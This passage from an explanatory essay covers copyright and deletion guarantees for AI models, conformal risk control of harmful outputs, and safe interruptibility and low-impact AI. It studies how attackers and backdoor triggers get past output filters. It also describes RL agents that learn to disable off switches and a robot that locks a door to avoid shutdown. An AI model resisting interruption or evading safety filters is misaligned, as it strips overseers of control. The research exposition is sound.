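3. Give each output the smaller of its two probabilities, then divide by the total Z so that the results add up to 1.

For any protected work, one of the two models was trained without it, and the smaller of their two probabilities can't exceed that model's. So k is at most log₂(1/Z). If the two models' distributions overlap by half, Z is 0.5 and k is at most 1.

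### When near access-freeness fails

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that this construction can copy a work word for word. Suppose the first model always answers a certain prompt with a memorised poem, while the second gives that poem a probability of one in a billion. The poem is the only output with a positive probability under both models. Z is therefore one in a billion, and dividing by it makes the combined model output the poem every time. The theorem still holds, but k is about 30 for this prompt, so the bound allows a probability of 1. In Cohen's example, the prompt contains only the poem's ideas, which copyright does not protect, so the user has done nothing wrong.

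Keeping k small for every prompt doesn't solve the problem, because the guarantee covers one answer at a time. Suppose the safe model answers by tossing a fair coin, and the real model, asked for any bit of its training data, answers correctly 53.6% of the time. This meets the definition with k = 0.1. A user who repeats each question often enough and takes the majority answer can recover the whole dataset.

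Another objection, which Cohen attributes to Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, is that someone who copied a work has no legal defence in saying that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Cohen agrees that this defence fails. The real model did have access to the work, whatever the safe model would have done, so near access-freeness can help only by making similar outputs unlikely.

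Cohen's replacement borrows from clean-room design, in which engineers build a compatible product from a description without seeing the original. It compares what a user produces, after as many prompts as she likes, in reality and in a clean room, where the model's training data contains neither the protected work nor anything derived from it. Training is (κ, β)-clean if every user who would copy with probability at most β in the clean room copies with probability at most κ in reality. The guarantee does not cover a user who pastes in a poem and asks for a copy, because she would have copied it in the clean room too.

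Differentially private training meets this definition if the dataset is "golden", meaning that at most one item in it derives from any given protected work. Entering the clean room then removes at most one record, and post-processing covers everything the user does with the model. Adding up the risk over N protected works gives

κ = (e^ε · N + 1) · β + N · δ.

Suppose ε = 2, there are 20,000 works, and δ is negligible. A user whose clean-room risk is one in a billion then has a real risk of at most 0.015%. If her clean-room risk is one in a million, her real risk is at most about 15%. Cohen conjectures that careful users can achieve a clean-room risk somewhere around these two values, but nobody, including the user, can check this.

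Cohen considers it expensive but feasible to build a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items, and "hopeless" to build one large enough for pre-training. He also proposes a simpler rule for deciding who pays for copying. The developer pays if the copied work appears too often in the training data, which experts could determine by examining the data.

### Retrained models as evidence

An AI company might retrain its model without a plaintiff's work and show the court that the new model produces the same output, to argue that the output didn't come from that work. Cooper and colleagues call this reasoning "tempting but incorrect", because the remaining data may contain other works derived from the plaintiff's. For example, CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, which it apparently learned from people's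 personal photographs.

A plaintiff who shows that the output changes after retraining has weak evidence, because even two models trained on the same data can give different outputs.

Courts may focus on the outputs themselves. An adviser to the EU's top court has suggested that Google could be liable for infringing responses from its Gemini models, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

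### What a developer can do with a request

Developers have several ways to respond to a deletion request, and most methods that researchers propose for generative AI suppress outputs instead of removing data:

| Response | What happens to the current model | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter prompts or answers | Nothing | The record's influence on the weights |
| Train the model not to give certain answers | Its weights change | Possibly the information, which some prompts may bring out |
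| Leave the record out of the next training run | Nothing until the next model replaces it | The record's influence on the current model |
| Retrain immediately | A new model replaces it | Copies of the record and data about similar people |

A developer who retrains can collect deletion requests and handle them together. California gives businesses 45 days to respond to a request, and they can extend this to 90. Sharded training can't help with existing models that were trained without it, because a developer has to choose it before training.

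A filter that blocks answers about the patient has to recognise her details, so the hospital may need to keep some of the information she asked it to erase. The hospital would then fail Garg and colleagues' test, because its memory would differ from that of a hospital she had never contacted.

Cooper and colleagues describe four mismatches between unlearning methods and what policymakers hope to achieve with them. First, suppressing an output does not remove the data behind it. Second, removing data does not reliably suppress the output, as when Liu and colleagues' retrained models completed passages missing from their training data. Third, a model is not the same as its outputs, which also depend on the prompt. If someone supplies the patient's age and address, a model that never saw her record might infer her illness from similar patients. California's regulators treat such inferences as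 personal information when a business uses them to build a profile. Fourth, an output is not the same as what someone does with it. A harmless-looking answer about one chemical reaction could give somebody the last step of a dangerous recipe.

The right response therefore depends on the patient's complaint. If she objects that the hospital used her record without consent, retraining without it resolves her complaint, even if the new model can still infer her illness from other patients' data. If she wants to stop the model from revealing her illness, retraining may not be enough, and the hospital also needs to control the model's outputs.

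## Comparing runs or limiting outputs

In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) argue that researchers who work on deletion should aim to limit how often the deployed model gives harmful answers, instead of trying to make it resemble a retrained one. A deletion guarantee could then certify, for example, that the model reveals a user's private information at most 1% of the time.

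Under their definition, the model must give acceptable answers to at least a share 1 − α of questions from the retained data and fail to do so on at least a share β of questions from the forgotten data. The developer decides what counts as acceptable and can meet both targets by any means, such as changing the weights or adding a filter.

### Certifying a rate of harmful answers

Alkhatib and colleagues propose certifying such rates with learn-then-test, a statistical method that derives a limit from a sample of graded answers. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a closely related method with a simpler calculation. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) applies conformal risk control to language models, for measures such as the rate of safety violations.

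Suppose the company with the pathogen document puts a filter between its model and its users. The filter gives each answer a hazard score and withholds any answer above a cutoff. The company collects n questions of the kind that users ask, and experts grade the model's answers. Let R(λ) be the average loss on these calibration questions when the filter has strictness λ, and let B be the largest possible loss. Conformal risk control chooses the least strict setting for which

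n/(n + 1) · R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

If the loss is 1 when a harmful answer gets through and 0 otherwise, B is 1. With 999 questions and a target of 1%, the rule becomes (k + 1)/1,000 ≤ 0.01, where k is the number of harmful answers that get through, so k can be at most nine. The company can use the least strict cutoff that meets this limit.

The proof adds the next user's question to the 999 and takes the least strict cutoff at which at most ten of the thousand lead to a harmful answer. If every order of the thousand questions is equally likely, the next user's question is equally likely to be any of them, so its chance of being one of those ten is at most 1%. The company can't calculate this cutoff, because it hasn't seen the last question. But at the company's own cutoff, at most nine of the 999 lead to a harmful answer, so at most ten of the thousand do, which means its cutoff is at least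 as strict. A stricter cutoff never lets through more harmful answers, so the 1% limit holds for the company's cutoff too.

The method works with any model, however the company trained it, but very low limits need a lot of data. Even if no harmful answer gets through, the rule requires 1/(n + 1) ≤ α, so a limit of one in a million takes at least 999,999 graded answers. A low limit can also force the company to withhold many answers. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) considers limits on the error rate among released answers. If 24% of a model's answers are wrong and the target is 10%, even a perfect filter has to withhold at least 15.6% of them.

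The 1% is also an average over questions, so the model may be far more dangerous on some of them. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. The model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them when it always chose its most likely next token, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. If each answer to a question has a 1% chance of being harmful, someone who asks it 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A developer can look for the more dangerous questions by estimating the risk of each one separately. Angell and colleagues do this by sampling from a version of the model steered towards harmful answers, then reweighting the results. They can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500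 samples.

### When an attacker writes the questions

The proof assumes that the next question resembles the calibration questions, but an attacker can choose one that does not. If attackers send 5% of the questions and the rest resemble the calibration questions, the attackers could succeed every time, and the overall rate of harmful answers could rise to almost 6%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the limit weakens gradually as future inputs move away from the calibration data. If a developer knows how much more common each kind of question will be in use than in her sample, she can reweight the sample to compensate. But she doesn't know this for attackers' questions, and no weight can help with a kind of question that could never have appeared in the sample. The method can also cover attacks from a set the developer fixes in advance, such as all changes below a certain size to a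 picture. She then grades each calibration example by the worst result any change in the set can produce. For text, she would have to find the worst of all possible rewordings. This is a serious gap because Angell and colleagues found that even ordinary rewording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

Tests confirm that the assumption matters. Kotte calibrated filters on one dataset and used them on another, in 16 pairings where the model's error rate was above the target. In 14 of them, the error rate among released answers was also above the target, even though nobody was attacking. A monitor that was given the correct answer after each output avoided such failures by certifying none of the 16 pairings.

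In *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), an adversary controlled only the order of medical and mathematical questions. Conformal risk control withheld every answer in nine of 16 settings and missed its target in four of the other seven. Learn-then-test withheld every answer in ten settings and missed its target in four of the other six. A method designed for adversarial sequences never missed its target but withheld every answer in nine settings.

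Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge the problem and think it can be managed with methods designed for data that changes, such as *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023). That may be reasonable when users' questions drift over time, but it is much less convincing when someone is searching for the one question that gets past the safeguard.

A certificate of indistinguishability holds for any questions an attacker asks, because asking them is post-processing. The difference is clearest for a backdoor. A sample of 999 ordinary questions won't contain the secret trigger phrase, so the filter can meet its target on the sample and still fail whenever the attacker uses the phrase. If the company instead deletes all the planted documents with a small ε, the phrase is almost as unlikely to cause harm as in a model that never saw them. The company has to find every planted document but doesn't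 need to know the phrase or what the backdoor does.

### Objections to the retrained model as a standard

Alkhatib and colleagues also argue that the comparison with a retrained model is itself flawed, partly because models with nearly the same weights can behave very differently. They reversed the signs of some first-layer weights in five image classifiers. This moved the weights by at most 2% of their overall length, but accuracy fell by 12 to 82 percentage points.

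This is a good argument against judging a deletion by the distance between two sets of weights. However, they also reject (ε, δ)-indistinguishability, which limits the probability of every set of models, including the set of all models that answer a certain prompt with the pathogen recipe, rather than the distance between weights. If retraining and then asking would produce the recipe with probability 0.1%, then at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, deleting and then asking produces it with probability at most about 0.27%.

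The clerk's correction shows how the two ideas differ. His estimate of 1.1 is close to the true mean of 1.0, but someone who learns only whether the published number is above 1.05 can still tell them apart. If he adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.97, the answer is "yes" about 52% of the time in the run that gives 1.1 and 48% in the run that gives 1.0. Closeness alone guarantees nothing about outputs, so certified methods add noise.

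Alkhatib and colleagues also show that a model from a certified method, Koloskova and colleagues' noisy fine-tuning, relied on different parts of a picture than a retrained model did. But the certificate compares probability distributions, and two retrained models can also differ visibly, as Yang and Yeung found for language models. The certificate also does not guarantee a match with ordinary retraining. The objection is stronger against the many deletion methods that have no certificate and whose developers only try to approximate a retrained model.

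They next object that a dishonest company can forge a training log, so an outsider can't verify even a perfect deletion. The possibility of forgery makes a guarantee hard to audit, but the guarantee can still be true. If the hospital retrained without the patient's record, the new model contains nothing from it, whether or not the hospital can prove this.

Claims about outputs are easier to check. If none of 300 randomly chosen answers is harmful, an auditor can reject a harmful-answer rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. But a dishonest company could show the auditor a different model from the one it sells. The auditor also needs some of the data the model was meant to forget in order to test the model on it, which could mean giving the patient's record to yet another organisation.

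The remaining objection, that the retrained model may itself misbehave, is correct. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained on openly licensed pictures, yet it can draw Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob, Spider-Man and Darth Vader. Alkhatib and colleagues also cite a language model that outputs the word "Quaffle", the name of a ball in the Harry Potter books, although its developers tried to remove its knowledge of the books. This is weaker evidence, because the developers altered a model already trained on the books instead of training one without them.

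The objection also applies to classifiers. Retraining a classifier without certain photographs reduced its accuracy on them from 84% to 33%. But when Alkhatib and colleagues had the retrained classifier list every label it scored as plausible, the list included the right one almost as often as before. A developer who has to prevent a certain output therefore needs to do more than match the retrained model.

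However, forcing the model to fail on the forgotten data can harm the person who asked for deletion, because unusually frequent errors about the patient would reveal that the hospital once had her record. Alkhatib and colleagues see a similar danger in giving one fixed answer to every question about forgotten data. They consider it equally necessary to protect against people who extract training data from the weights, but leave that to separate research. A limit on outputs does not provide that protection, since anyone with the weights can remove a filter or train the model further.

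### Learning as if nobody had interrupted

Sometimes the comparison between runs is the goal itself. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay in. Its owner wants it to learn the value of each job as if nobody had interrupted it. Limiting how often the robot does something harmful would not achieve this, because sorting boxes is harmless.

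Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as someone pressing a button that temporarily makes the agent carry out a prescribed action instead of the one it chose. The agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually learns behaviour that would be optimal if nobody ever interrupted it again.

Whether an agent has this property can depend on one term in its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of learning from rewards. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s, and count a reward one step later as worth only γ times as much. After the agent earns a reward r and reaches a new situation s′, each method moves its estimate towards a target:

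Q-learning: r + γ · (the highest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′)

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, the action the agent actually takes next).

Orseau and Armstrong's proof about Sarsa uses a small example with γ = 0.5. The agent can stay and earn 0.9 at each step, which is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + … = 1.8, or move and earn 1 at each step, which is worth 2. But after it moves, someone forces it half the time to take an action that earns nothing.

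Suppose the agent starts with the correct values for a world without interruptions. The forced action is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the best action is worth 2. Sarsa's target for moving on is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 after an interruption and 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 otherwise. The average is 1.75, which is less than the 1.8 for staying, so Sarsa learns to avoid the place where people interrupt it. Q-learning uses the value of the best available action even when the agent is forced to take a different one, so its target is 2 in both cases and it keeps moving on.

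The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of situations and an agent that keeps trying every action in each of them. The agent must therefore ignore some interruptions at first, and obey them with a probability that rises only slowly towards 1. The guarantee covers only the agent's long-run behavior and doesn't limit what it does before then. Sarsa gains the same property if its target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

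*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the result for Q-learning to any rule that changes an agent's actions. In the paper's tests, Q-learning and the corrected Sarsa learned to leave an off switch alone. Ordinary Sarsa learned to disable it, as did an evolutionary method that directly searches for the behaviour with the most reward.

Ignoring such changes can also be a defect. In another test, an agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves were random. Q-learning and the corrected Sarsa drank it, because they learned as if their chosen actions would always happen. Ordinary Sarsa and the evolutionary method avoided it.

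The property also depends on how the interruption works. If a person cuts the robot's power instead of replacing its action, the lost reward becomes part of the experience used in Q-learning, and the robot can learn to avoid the power cut.

The same thing happens when one agent's interruptions affect another. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, except when Bob's car is so close behind that braking could cause a collision. Bob's car learns to follow closely because then neither car has to slow down. As a result, Adam can no longer brake safely. Using a safely interruptible method in each car separately does not prevent this, because Bob's car treats Adam's braking as ordinary traffic. The paper proves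 that agents can avoid the problem if they can detect interruptions and remove the affected experiences from their training data.

None of this stops a planner from resisting an interruption that it foresees. Suppose the warehouse robot has a model of the world that includes the rain, the person and the button, and chooses the plan with the highest predicted reward. It can predict that the person will shut it down, and that locking the door first would prevent this, even if nobody has ever interrupted it. The robot would lock the door whether or not its training included interruptions, so comparing the two runs would reveal no problem.

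Orseau and Armstrong's definition is somewhat stricter than this comparison, because the learned behaviour must be optimal for a world without further interruptions. Locking the door is not optimal in that world if it reduces reward at all, but the definition allows it if it doesn't. The definition also allows mistakes early in training, and locking the door once may be enough to prevent later interruptions.

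Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker, long-run-average version of the property for one idealised planner, which chooses actions as if it will always be able to carry them out. They think AIXI, a better-known ideal planner, is a poor candidate because it does not explore enough. They leave open how to handle scheduled interruptions, such as a daily shutdown at 2 a.m. An agent should prepare for these by finishing or securing its work, which it can't do if it acts as if they will never happen.

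### A world in which the AI stayed off

A planner might be safer if its goal included a comparison between runs. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose giving an AI the goal

U = u − μR,

where u measures success at its task, R measures how much the world differs from one in which nobody ever switched the AI on, and μ sets the weight of this penalty. Here the AI's own activity is the input missing from the counterfactual run. The start signal passes through a wire that has a tiny chance of failing, so the AI can estimate what the world would be like if the signal had not arrived.

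The two worlds can never be identical, so Armstrong and Levinstein suggest several ways to measure the difference. One uses billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest change in the probability of any combination of their values. An AI that took over the world would probably disturb many of these facts. Another measure imagines an observer about fifty years later who examines randomly chosen evidence to work out whether the AI was ever on. The impact is lower if the observer needs more evidence.

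Choosing the baseline is difficult. If the signal failed, people would probably notice and try again, so the baseline world would soon contain the same AI. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest getting the AI to disregard such attempts, but then it compares the real world with an unlikely one. They also propose sealing the AI off so that nobody can tell whether it is on. Otherwise, news that it had done something could affect economic policy or the development of other AIs, and doing nothing might be its only low-impact option. Gradually lowering μ could then take the AI straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

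The baseline also counts useful changes as impact. If an asteroid is about to hit the Earth, a low-impact AI will not help deflect it, because that would be a large change from the world without the AI, where the asteroid hits. Armstrong and Levinstein's solution uses two AIs, each calculating one of the two coordinates needed to aim a laser at the asteroid. Each AI considers only worlds in which the other is off. The laser misses in those worlds, so giving the correct coordinate has little impact. Since both AIs are actually on, the laser hits. The method fails if either AI can observe that the other is on.

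Several AIs can also cause a large change together while each has a low impact by its own measure. This can happen because each AI's baseline removes only that AI, and the combined effect may hardly depend on any single one. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, but they call this a patch and would prefer a proof that no further problems remain.
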